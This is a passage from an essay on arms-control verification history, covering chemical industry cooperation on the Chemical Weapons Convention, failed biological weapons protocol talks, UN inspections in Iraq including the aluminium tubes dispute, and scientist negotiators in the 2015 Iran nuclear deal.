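The companies' attitude was an obstacle at first. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that the major producers had been divided over inspections that would intrude on private industry more than ever before.

Greco writes that the talks gained momentum after the Iran-Iraq War, in which chemical weapons killed soldiers and civilians, and after relations between Washington and Moscow improved. From then on, the main Western trade associations cooperated. They supported a treaty in principle, insisted on protection for trade secrets, and began meeting the negotiators regularly in Geneva.

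In September 1989 the Australian government invited officials from about 65 countries and representatives of the chemical industry to a conference in Canberra. The Los Angeles Times reported that representatives of 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a treaty. In a statement published by PM Transcripts, the Australian prime minister called this the industry's first collective declaration of support, though his own government had organised the event and the pledge was not binding. The industry's detailed work afterwards was probably more useful. In June 1991 its main associations gave the negotiators a joint document on how to verify that civilian plants were not making weapons.

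The companies had their own reasons to help. The Los Angeles Times noted that European firms had been implicated in Libya's attempts to make chemical weapons. Ten years into inspections, openDemocracy explained that the industry had wanted a way to show it was not involved in such work. Chemical companies were also more used to inspections than most businesses because, as Greco points out, many governments already monitored their plants closely to protect health and the environment.

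The company engineers had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise in running a chemical plant, which few diplomats had. For example, an engineer would know that a plant may use the same vessels for several products in one year, so an inspector who looks only at the vessels would miss last month's product, which the batch records show. However, the engineer's employer benefits if inspections are rare and superficial. AI companies have the same conflict of interest when they help write rules for AI.

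#### Trying inspections before agreeing to them

Governments could hold trial inspections to learn what a real one would reveal or cost, rather than rely on what the industry told them. Officials and company staff acted as inspectors and hosts at a real plant, followed the draft rules and reported the results to the other negotiators. An archive run by CBW Events, a service that follows both treaties, lists an Australian paper on such a trial from June 1986. By the end of the decade many countries had held national trial inspections, and Greco considered them a rich source of improvements to the draft.

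The trials seem to have helped with two parts of the text. In 1989 the rolling text required governments only to report data on Schedule 3 chemicals, with no routine visits. In February 1992 Australia gave the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva a report on a trial inspection at a Schedule 3 plant and a survey of its own chemical industry. The final treaty provided for routine inspections of Schedule 3 plants and of plants making unlisted organic chemicals. Including the second group closed a gap, because a plant that makes pesticides or flame retardants may have much of the equipment needed to make nerve agents even if it has never handled a listed chemical.

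The other part was the challenge inspection, made at short notice with hardly any right to refuse. The United States proposed it in 1984, and the Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted the principle in 1987. American officials then had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see at American military sites. Greco reports that by 1991 a growing number of them wanted a limited right of refusal, more to protect military secrets than commercial ones. By then the government, rather than the industry, found inspections hard to accept.

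British officials had meanwhile been practising challenge inspections at their own military sites, including some very sensitive ones. They found that, with preparation, they could let inspectors in and still protect most secrets. The treaty's rules on managed access largely follow this approach. The trials did not settle how much a determined cheat could use these protections to hide, because the hosts in a practice inspection usually have nothing illegal to hide.

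#### The Australian team

In March 1992 Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister, presented a complete draft treaty to speed up the talks. According to *The Australia Group at 40*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the small team he had put together in Geneva included the officials Martine Letts and Chris Moraitis, the international law adviser Tim McCormack and the scientific adviser Bob Mathews. The article credits Mathews with drafting the schedules and the technical annexes and with widening the inspections of industry.

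This may be too much credit. Bernauer's guide shows that the rolling text of August 1989 already divided chemicals into three schedules and included a protocol on inspections. Mathews was improving a design that dozens of delegations had worked on for years. Still, the team had a useful mix of expertise. Its scientist could say which chemicals belonged on a list, its lawyer could say what a clause would require a state to do, and they worked on the same document.

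### The inspectors and the seven-year limit

The OPCW's inspectors have included chemists, chemical engineers, weapons specialists and medical staff. Most professional staff can serve no more than seven years. The limit opens posts to people from more countries, brings in people with recent industry experience, and makes it harder for anyone to build a career on pleasing a particular government.

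The OPCW also loses a lot of experience because of its seven-year limit on service. If everyone stayed for the full seven years and hiring were even, an inspectorate of 140 would have to replace 20 people a year, and the average inspector would have served for only three and a half years. Seven years after an inspection, nobody who took part in it would still work there. The loss matters more now because the OPCW finished overseeing the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023, so new inspectors have few chances to learn what a real chemical weapon looks like. The organisation has made exceptions to the limit and has rehired some former inspectors.

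Routine inspections have worked well. Manley (2002), in *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, counted more than 1,200 in the first five years and called the system a resounding success, though he was on the OPCW's staff. According to openDemocracy, the total had passed 2,800 after ten years, and more than 1,100 of those were at commercial plants and did not overburden the companies.

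These numbers show that companies can tolerate inspectors, but not that inspectors would catch a government that hides its weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which the OPCW helped remove, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons. Challenge inspections exist for cases like this, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty state, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

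### VEREX and the 21 measures

In 1991 the members of the biological weapons treaty asked a group of government experts whether anyone could verify compliance with it. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador. It was instructed to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Like the seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts, it was not supposed to decide whether those measures would be good enough for a treaty.

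VEREX's *Report* (1993) lists 21 measures. In the first version of the list, 12 of them could be done off-site, such as reading scientific publications, collecting declarations and taking satellite photographs. The other nine required a visit and included interviewing staff, checking equipment, auditing records, taking samples, giving medical examinations and leaving instruments in place.

The experts judged each measure by the information it would provide, whether it could tell forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and trade secrets. They agreed that no single measure could show whether a country was breaking the treaty. They then looked at five combinations, one of which included declarations, shared information, satellite photographs and visual inspection. A photograph might show a large new building, the country might declare it as a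 vaccine plant, and an inspector could check whether the equipment inside suited vaccine production. The experts found that some combinations were more useful than the same measures used separately, but others would keep or even add to the weaknesses of the individual measures.

Their hardest problem was deciding which agents, and how much of each, should count. Many of the measures would need an agreed list, which VEREX considered difficult to draw up. The treaty bans agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, but quantity means very little for a living organism. Some bacteria can double every 20 minutes in good conditions, so one cell could become about a billion in ten hours. An inspector who found only a few harmless-looking vials could not conclude that the country was unable to produce a weapon. The chemical treaty can exempt a plant below 10 or 200 tonnes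 from routine inspection because an army would need tonnes of agent, but no comparable threshold exists for anthrax.

The Netherlands and Canada also reported on a practice inspection they had organised at a large vaccine plant, and Britain reported on one at a plant where a drug company developed its production methods. All three said the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. Two visits, reported by the governments that had organised them, were not much evidence, and VEREX noted that the protection of secrets needed more work.

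VEREX concluded by consensus that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty. The finding was cautious, but enough to take the subject to the diplomats.

### The protocol talks, 1995 to 2001

In 1994 the treaty's members set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Dando and Whitby (2025) reprint its mandate, which asked for measures that would apply to all relevant facilities and be reliable, cheap, fair to all countries and as unintrusive as possible. Probably no measure could do well on all of these.

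The group began work in 1995 and divided it by subject among "Friends of the Chair". Ali Mohammadi of Iran was in charge of definitions, Stephen Pattison of Britain of compliance, and Tóth of openness between members (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1996). By 2001 Tóth was chairing the talks and had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare certain sites, such as biodefence laboratories and those handling the most dangerous pathogens. A small international body would have visited randomly chosen sites from among those declared and investigated suspected violations.

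The drug companies never became partners the way the chemical companies had. The main American trade group accepted that inspectors might investigate a serious accusation, but opposed routine visits. It had sound technical reasons to worry about trade secrets. A biotechnology plant's most valuable secret may be the strain of microbe that makes the product, and anyone who leaves with a few living cells can grow more, whereas a chemical sample can reveal a recipe but does not reproduce. Drug companies also feared that a visit from weapons inspectors would frighten investors and the public.

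Some governments responded to these worries by holding more trial visits, including a joint one by Britain and Brazil in 1996. The trials generally suggested that managed access could protect a company's secrets. They had little effect on the American companies, which had not helped design the visits and had no strong reason to want a protocol.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft and that no changes to the wording would fix it. He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and trade secrets at risk. The talks ran by consensus, so the American refusal ended them. In December the United States tried to abolish the group's mandate, and the treaty's members suspended their conference for a year.

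Supporters of the protocol expected visits to make cheating more awkward and expensive, because a government would have to keep up a false story in front of experts. They did not claim that visits would reliably find a hidden weapons programme, and they would have settled for deterring some violations. The American objection assumed that verification should be able to detect violations. As Gallagher argues about nuclear testing, no scientific finding can settle how much verification is enough. VEREX's admission that no measure was reliable alone could support either position.

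The concern about biodefence also involved specific projects. In September 2001 American newspapers revealed that government scientists had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and had assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government said the work was defensive, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

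### The working group of 2023 to 2026

The members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group has covered seven subjects. One is compliance and verification, and another is scientific advice. The group also works by consensus.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed leaving the design of inspections to another group, which would meet for about 20 days a year. That group would consider declarations, visits, investigations and possibly a new agency, and would report to a conference expected in 2032. The draft also encouraged governments to try out inspection methods with the relevant industries and share what they learned, much as the chemical negotiators had done. It would enlarge the treaty's support office from four staff to seven.

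The working group hoped to finish in December 2025 but closed that session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It met again in February and August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that by the end of August delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally. That figure somewhat overstates their progress, because any state can still abandon the agreed parts if the whole document fails. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in recent sessions, and at the August meeting the United States questioned the wording on "legally-binding" measures.

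The delegates made progress on verification by leaving more to specialists. The Dutch facilitator proposed that the future group discuss forbidden activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment. According to a United Nations transcript, the text was deliberately general so that it did not "prescribe too much what experts should talk about". The delegates then agreed on almost all of this part. The compromise was sensible, but it postponed the disputes over what an inspector could see.

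The planned system for scientific advice would have a large group open to every member and a smaller committee of experts to write reports. The experts would act as individuals instead of representing their governments. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the OPCW's scientific advisory board as one model. The board's 25 members serve in a personal capacity and are informally balanced by region and sex. In August the delegates had still not agreed on what to do about an expert who failed to declare a conflict of interest.

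Some delegations had only one person available for most of the session. When the chair split the discussion into parallel groups, these delegations could not follow everything, let alone judge technical proposals on several subjects. The organisers had paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend. According to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), the working group was due to hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) doubted whether the group had made enough progress in August to finish on time.

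Verification research has continued outside the negotiations. UNIDIR reports that researchers at VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, and at King's College London have mapped the steps a country might take from obtaining a pathogen to building a weapon, and examined which steps various measures would reveal. Two universities in Hamburg are in the early stages of developing an AI system to detect when a facility's bacteria stop behaving like the declared strain, without showing inspectors the details of the process. If it works, it could partly address the drug companies' objection about trade secrets.

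### Which explanation fits best

The two treaties differed in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference, though it can still weaken some explanations.

The chemical industry's support is the explanation most relevant to staffing. According to openDemocracy, the treaty's provisions on industry were possible only because of this support. It probably mattered most in Washington, where the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the 67 needed. American chemical companies lobbied for approval, partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out. Their trade association estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. No comparable group of companies stood to lose money if the biological protocol failed.

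However, Greco's account suggests that the chemical companies began to cooperate only after governments were serious about a treaty. Once a ban seemed likely, they had more to gain from shaping it than from fighting it. If so, political progress partly caused their cooperation, which then made further progress easier. Drug companies, by contrast, could reasonably expect opposition to be enough to stop the biological protocol.

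The science mattered too. Inspectors can use amounts, lists and records to check a chemical plant far more easily than a laboratory that grows living organisms. But science cannot be the whole explanation, because both treaties cover toxins such as ricin, a poison from castor beans. A plant that makes a kilogram of ricin a year has to declare it to the OPCW and accept inspectors, while the biological treaty provides no way to check the same plant. VEREX also found some measures that would help with living agents. The science made biological inspections less informative, which made governments and companies less willing to accept the burdens of inspection.

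The end of the Cold War explains the timing of the chemical treaty well, but not the failure of the biological talks, which also took place after it. Soviet leaders had begun to accept foreign inspectors, and neither superpower needed its chemical weapons much. The Arms Control Association's *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination* describes both stockpiles as militarily irrelevant by then, with weapons that were corroding and leaking. But low military value had the opposite effect in 1972, when governments decided that a biological ban did not need inspectors because the weapons were of little military use.

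American politics was the immediate cause of the failure in 2001. A new administration that distrusted multilateral treaties had taken office in January. But the Clinton administration had been divided over routine visits and had done little to win over the drug companies. Other countries also had objections. Russia wanted agreed lists and quantities, and Iran and several others wanted fewer controls on exports of biological technology. Even if the United States had accepted the draft, consensus would have been far from certain.

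The order of events may matter as much as any of these. The chemical talks put the ban and the inspectors in the same treaty, so a state could not get the ban without accepting the inspectors. By 1995 every member of the biological treaty already had its ban and could reject inspectors without losing it. The biological experts therefore needed stronger evidence than the chemical experts had, but they had fewer trials, a harder scientific problem and no industry that wanted them to succeed. Meanwhile, UN inspectors in Iraq were searching for both kinds of weapon, and their powers were far greater than those either treaty offered.

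## Weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and inspectors could go anywhere in the country to check. The council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which set up a small Action Team for Iraq.

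### What the routine inspections had missed

Since 1969, Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons. The IAEA checks that promise through safeguards, which resemble an audit. A state declares its nuclear material, then inspectors measure it and compare the result with the records.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, twice a year and found the declared material in order. David Kay, an IAEA official who later led three inspections in Iraq, harshly criticised these visits in *Iraqi Inspections* (1993). He wrote that the inspectors went to three places within 100 metres of each other and never asked to see any of the site's other 80 or so buildings. He thought even a refusal would have been informative. Iraq also cheated inside the declared facilities, where it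 secretly made about three grams of plutonium.

Davis and Kay (1992) are more forgiving in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, pointing out that safeguards covered only declared material. The IAEA could call for special inspections but had never done so, and no treaty member had asked for one in Iraq. The agency's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services. Hiring weapon designers for the safeguards department would therefore have achieved little, because they would have had no reason to enter the buildings where they might have recognised signs of weapons work.

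Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran much of Iraq's secret programme, told Kay that Saddam Hussein had once asked him whether staying in the treaty would hinder the work. Jaffar had answered at once that it would not. By 1991 the programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

### Who recognised the calutrons

The inspectors' best-known discovery was a set of calutrons, a type of machine that American scientists had used in the 1940s to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and a bomb needs a high concentration of the slightly lighter uranium-235. A calutron sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which curves their paths. For a given voltage and magnetic field, each path's radius is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass.

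The square root of 238/235 is about 1.006, so if the lighter atoms follow a curve with a radius of 1 metre, the heavier ones follow a curve with a radius about 6 millimetres larger. After half a circle the two beams are about 13 millimetres apart, and separate containers can collect them. The method takes huge magnets and a great deal of electricity. The United States dropped it once a more efficient method worked, and American analysts assumed that Iraq would not use such a slow method, according to *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Davis and Kay add that independent experts made the same mistake.

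*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the first inspection team, in May 1991, already included enrichment and weapons experts supplied by governments, alongside IAEA generalists. At Tarmiya, a calutron plant north of Baghdad, the team noticed that the electricity supply did not fit Iraq's story that the site made transformers. Even with these experts, the team could not say what the site was really for.

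Within weeks, a defector described a huge electromagnetic enrichment project, and satellite photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first team left. Veterans of the American wartime calutron programme then studied the team's photographs of the Tarmiya buildings. A history published by Y-12, the Tennessee plant that housed the original calutrons, names one of these veterans as John Googin, a chemist who had worked there since 1944, and credits him with quickly identifying the Iraqi sites. It also says missiles then destroyed the sites, which is probably wrong because Davis and Kay describe air raids on Tarmiya and its twin plant during the Gulf War, before any inspector arrived.

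The veterans had contributory expertise in a technology that hardly anyone had used for 45 years. They helped interpret what others had collected, but it is hard to say how much they added to the defector's account. Younger specialists' knowledge could mislead them. At al-Atheer, where Iraq planned to develop its bomb, an inspector of about 35 from an American weapons laboratory told Kay that the site could not be for weapons because it would not meet current American workplace safety standards. Modern weapon designers also thought Iraq's simulation software was primitive, while people from the early American and British programmes could see that it was much better than what they had used.

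"Nuclear weapons expert" was too broad a category for choosing inspectors. Iraq was building something crude by modern standards, so the most useful inspectors were people who had seen crude methods work.

### Getting the proof

Kay, who led the search for the discs, was a political scientist. He had sat in on physics seminars for years but, by his own account, could not do the work. In Kay and Sutterlin's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), he recalls that American officials would not let his team show the Iraqis the satellite photographs. Iraqi officials could then say they had no idea what the team was looking for.

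On 23 June 1991 guards kept the inspectors out of a military base where they could hear heavy equipment moving. When the Iraqis let them in three days later, the base was empty. On 28 June the team arrived without warning at another base, near Fallujah. The commander refused to open the gate but let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove round the base and, while Iraqi guards fired at them, photographed the calutron magnets on the trucks. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes on 7 July.

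Davis and Kay believe this was the first no-notice visit in the history of on-site inspection. Some IAEA safeguards inspectors told Kay afterwards that he should not have done it, because it put them in danger.

In September Kay led 45 specialists to two buildings in Baghdad, where they found plans for a nuclear weapon. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days, until the Security Council's support enabled it to leave with copies. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*, Kay and his deputy, Robert Gallucci, asked the guards to beat the two of them if they had to beat anyone, because they feared that colleagues with combat training would fight back.

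Technical knowledge and negotiating skill both mattered in these inspections, and they came from different people. One night Jaffar, who still denied having a weapons programme, explained in detail how Iraq would have built a bomb if it had wanted one. Kay says nobody could have learned some of those details from a book. A team without weapons experts might have left that meeting believing the denial.

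### UNSCOM's borrowed experts

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and went on paying them. This gave it skills that no international body had. The IAEA had many nuclear engineers but almost nobody who had worked on a nuclear weapon, so the five official nuclear powers nominated people who had. Most of the specialists on the chemical, biological and missile teams were serving military personnel who knew how to identify and destroy such weapons safely. The teams exposed a large biological weapons programme that Iraq had hidden for years. New Lines Magazine reports that by 1997 the inspectors were confident that they understood Iraq's banned weapons and that the weapons no longer existed.

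Governments also supplied intelligence, because even inspectors with unlimited access need to know which building to enter. American intelligence led Kay's team to the car park. Kay told Sutterlin that UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, had instructed him to brief intelligence officers after his missions so that their next tips would be better. He was also uneasy about how much the inspections had come to depend on intelligence. American officers would brief IAEA staff only at the American mission in Vienna, not in the UN building, and he thought this looked terrible.

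In late 1996, according to the Washington Institute, UNSCOM began systematically investigating how Iraq hid its weapons. This meant studying the security services, which also protected Saddam Hussein. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that inspectors had carried radio equipment that recorded the coded messages of his closest guards. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States then decoded them.

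Accusations of American interference had circulated in 1998. The reports of January 1999 were more damaging because they claimed that this information had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq the previous month. Richard Butler, Ekéus's successor, denied that his staff were spies (RFE/RL, *Iraq*, 1999). A spokesman for Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, rejected press accounts that Annan was convinced the spying had occurred (United Nations, 1999).

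In March a further report described hidden antennas that UNSCOM had not known about. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians had put them in the inspectors' equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. Listening for evidence of hidden weapons was arguably part of UNSCOM's job, but these antennas served only the United States. Their discovery made Butler's denials harder to believe, even if he had meant them.

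The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Other factors also contributed to UNSCOM's end. Iraq had stopped cooperating before the reports appeared, and Russia and France wanted to lift the sanctions. The scandal does not prove that secondment causes spying, since a government can also recruit a UN employee. But UNSCOM could not easily show whom its staff served when governments paid their salaries.

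### UNMOVIC's own employees

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its chairman was Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA during the years it missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme and when the programme was discovered in 1991. His organisational plan, published by the United Nations (2000), changed the terms on which inspectors worked.

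| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Mostly from the inspectors' own governments | From the UN, using Iraqi oil revenue |
| Loyalty | Most staff remained government employees | Staff could not take instructions from any government |
| Recruitment | Largely from industrial countries with advanced weapons | From as many regions as possible |
| Extra specialists | Lent by governments | Trained in advance, listed on a roster and given UN contracts |
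| Intelligence | Exchanged in both directions | Accepted from governments, with nothing given in return |

UNMOVIC could still accept an expert paid by someone else, but only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. It could receive intelligence only through Blix or one designated official, who had to judge whether it was useful. Training covered weapons, civilian industry, Iraqi sensitivities and how to handle a confrontation. The British government told Parliament in October 2002 that it knew of seven Britons working full-time for UNMOVIC, which did not have to tell the government whom it employed (Hansard, 2002).

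StrategyPage (2002) reported in June that UNMOVIC had 58 professional inspectors and 230 experts on call, and that 80 people had taken its month-long course. The last two figures are hard to reconcile because the plan required everyone on the roster to complete training first.

Critics said the new body was giving up experience. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained had to compete for the new posts. The plan acknowledged that knowledge had been lost. RFE/RL quoted the reply that there was "no reduction in the level of expertise", which is hard to believe of people who had never inspected anything in Iraq. Kay worried that governments would share less intelligence with a body that gave them nothing in return.

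UNMOVIC had little chance to prove either side right. Iraq kept it out until November 2002, and the inspectors left four months later, just before the American-led invasion. Robert Kelley, a senior member of the IAEA team in those months, says that many of the inspectors came from the American military and nuclear weapons laboratories and that most had been to Iraq before. The IAEA also still used borrowed staff, including Kelley, who was on loan from the US Department of Energy. The nuclear findings of 2003 are therefore weak evidence on whether direct employment works better than secondment. The OPCW has a longer record of direct employment.

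### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy from Hong Kong, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*. Until then the agencies had agreed that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) now argued that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Rotors and the casings of small rockets both have to withstand enormous forces, so the strength of the alloy could not show which of the two the tubes were for.

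CIA analysts relied heavily on Iraq's tight specifications for the tubes' dimensions and finish, which they thought rockets could not explain. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* recounts that specialists from the Oak Ridge, Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories reviewed this analysis and disagreed. They said the dimensions were far from ideal for a centrifuge and the tubes were more likely for rockets.

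The rocket was a copy of the Italian Medusa, which aircraft fire at ground targets. Kelley explains in *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* (2023) that Iraq had been trying since the 1980s to make a ground-launched version. The CIA asked the army's ground-weapons intelligence centre, which replied that ground-launched rockets did not need such precise tubes. This was true of most such rockets, but the centre apparently did not know that Iraq was copying one designed for aircraft. Kelley thinks the Air Force's laboratory would have recognised it.

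The CIA also argued that Iraq was paying a premium price for the tubes. But according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, the Department of Energy had asked an American manufacturer for a quote on the same tubes, and the quote was higher than the price Iraq had negotiated.

Some centrifuge engineers disagreed with the department. According to an account in National Review, told from the CIA's side, the agency brought in people from Oak Ridge who had built centrifuges, and they found the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. The CIA's outside contractors "did not know enough to disagree", according to a summary of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report reposted by 911plus. If these were the same people, they may have understood centrifuges well but known too little about Iraqi rockets, and so could have mistaken any strong tube for a rotor.

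#### A vote on an engineering question

In October 2002 the intelligence agencies combined their views in a National Intelligence Estimate. About ten agencies had one vote each. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reports that the CIA won a majority with the support of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and several military services. The Energy and State departments dissented. The Department of Energy, which was responsible for developing American centrifuges, had the same single vote as an agency that had never built one.

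The department's dissent was also weaker than it could have been. The US Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), an intelligence note from September, disputed the purpose of the tubes but accepted the view that Iraq was trying to "rejuvenate" its nuclear programme. A busy official could reasonably have concluded that the experts agreed about the threat and were disputing only one piece of evidence.

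President George W. Bush cited the tubes in his State of the Union address in January 2003, and Secretary of State Colin Powell did so at the Security Council on 5 February. They must have known that others disagreed, because The Washington Post (2003) had described the dispute in January.

Kelley reports that IAEA inspectors in Iraq meanwhile taught themselves about small rockets and examined Iraq's purchasing records, factories, tests and stockpiles. They also knew that Iraq already had thousands of identical tubes, which earlier inspectors had examined in the 1990s. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the council that he had no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets.

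After the invasion, the CIA's Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons and found none. It confirmed the rocket explanation. In 2004 the Senate committee concluded that the information available before the war had also pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

### Right in 2003, believed in 1990

The IAEA was right about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2003. ElBaradei reported on 7 March that inspectors had found no "evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived it. UNMOVIC was more cautious about chemical and biological weapons. Blix told the Security Council the same day that UNMOVIC would need months to resolve the remaining questions. When the war began, UNMOVIC had not concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons, but it had not claimed to find weapons that did not exist.

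Neither body persuaded the American government. Kelley says that a contact at the American mission in Vienna advised him to give up because "they don't want to hear what you have to say". Powell showed satellite photographs of what he called decontamination vehicles for chemical weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), inspectors who had visited the sites said they had tried to tell American officials that the vehicles were water trucks.

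It is less clear why officials ignored them. Kelley blames politics and groupthink, though he is defending his own team's work. The Senate committee asked whether the CIA had become an advocate for the centrifuge theory, but it found no evidence that analysts had changed their reports under pressure from the White House (*C.I.A. Held Back Iraqi Arms Data, U.S. Officials Say*). Both accounts could be true, since analysts can sincerely believe a theory while their superiors pass on only the reports that support it.

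The inspectors' history probably also hurt their credibility. Before 1991, many people had taken the IAEA's routine reports as evidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, although the reports covered only declared material. Officials who remembered that mistake had some reason to doubt the agency when it again found nothing in 2003, even though its access was far better by then. Kay, whom Iraqi officials had lied to in 1991, publicly argued before the war that Iraq had new weapons programmes. He then led the Iraq Survey Group and told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong".

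A different mix of inspectors would probably not have prevented the war. The teams of 2002 and 2003 included Americans with security clearances and weapons experience, whom Washington had good reason to consider competent and loyal. The American government also overruled its own centrifuge specialists. Staffing mattered more in 1991, when the Security Council wanted to know what Iraq was hiding and was willing to act on what inspectors found.

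The Acronym Institute later argued for making UNMOVIC permanent so that the UN would keep its expertise, but the Security Council closed it in 2007.

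## The Iran nuclear deal and its scientist negotiators

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Two senior officials with scientific training worked out much of the technical part. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, was a physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, had studied for his doctorate there. Iran was complying with the deal when the United States left it in 2018, so the deal's technical success can be judged separately from its political survival.

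### How the nuclear chiefs joined the talks

The diplomats missed a deadline in November 2014 and were stuck by early 2015. According to the HKS Student Policy Review, Moniz later recalled scientific sticking points that Secretary of State John Kerry and Iranian Foreign Minister Javad Zarif could not resolve. Salehi described the same impasse in an August 2015 interview translated by MEMRI. He said the main obstacle concerned Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment plant, and that Zarif had told colleagues the legal and political questions could not be settled before the technical ones.

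Ali Larijani, the speaker of Iran's parliament, pressed Salehi to join the talks. Salehi agreed on condition that his American counterpart came too. He thought Iran would lose prestige if one of its vice-presidents negotiated with a mere expert, and he wanted to face someone who could commit the American government. "An expert cannot make decisions," he said, because experts are always challenging each other. By his account, the United States accepted within hours. Salehi had an interest in claiming credit, but AP's *Top US, Iranian nuke officials joining Iran talks* (2015) also reported that the United States decided to send Moniz only after Iran had announced that Salehi would attend. Both men first attended the talks in Geneva on 21 February, according to Al-Monitor's *US, Iran energy chiefs join nuclear talks* (2015).

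Salehi recalled that an American expert rejected the basic assumption behind Iran's calculations but would not reveal the American one. Salehi then asked Moniz whether he had full authority to agree to a result, and Moniz said he did. Salehi challenged him to name one place that enriched uranium by the method the Americans were demanding. Moniz ended the meeting. The two men talked privately for two or three hours, then started again. Unlike Kissinger's private channel in 1971, this one included people who understood the technical details.

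Moniz also had a threshold to meet, unlike the American scientists at Geneva in 1958. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Faith still strong in Iran nuclear deal* (2016), the United States required that Iran need at least one year to produce enough material for one nuclear bomb, a period known as "breakout time". Moniz could therefore trade one technical limit for another, as long as the breakout time remained at least a year.

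The negotiators announced the outline of a deal in Lausanne on 2 April. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *What Do U.S. Negotiating Team Changes Mean for Iran Nuclear Talks?* pointed out that by June the remaining issues were less technical. Moniz had not joined the talks to work on those issues.

### Laboratories on call

Moniz's department oversaw the national laboratories, so the American team could test an idea before accepting it. The Los Angeles Times' *Top-secret U.S. replica of Iran nuclear sites key to weapons deal* (2015) reports that technicians used a replica of Iran's enrichment plants, built partly from centrifuges Libya had given up, to test different restrictions. NDTV's *In Atomic Labs Across US, a Race To Stop Iran* (2015), a syndicated New York Times story, describes how the laboratories answered questions from the talks, sometimes within hours.

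Late in 2014, the negotiators needed to know whether Iran would still be a year from a bomb if it ran more than 6,000 centrifuges at Natanz. A computer scientist at the Livermore laboratory and his team found that it would. Argonne National Laboratory refined an Iranian plan to redesign the unfinished Arak reactor so that it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium, the main alternative to enriched uranium for making a bomb. Both efforts began before Moniz joined the talks, so his arrival cannot explain all the technical progress.

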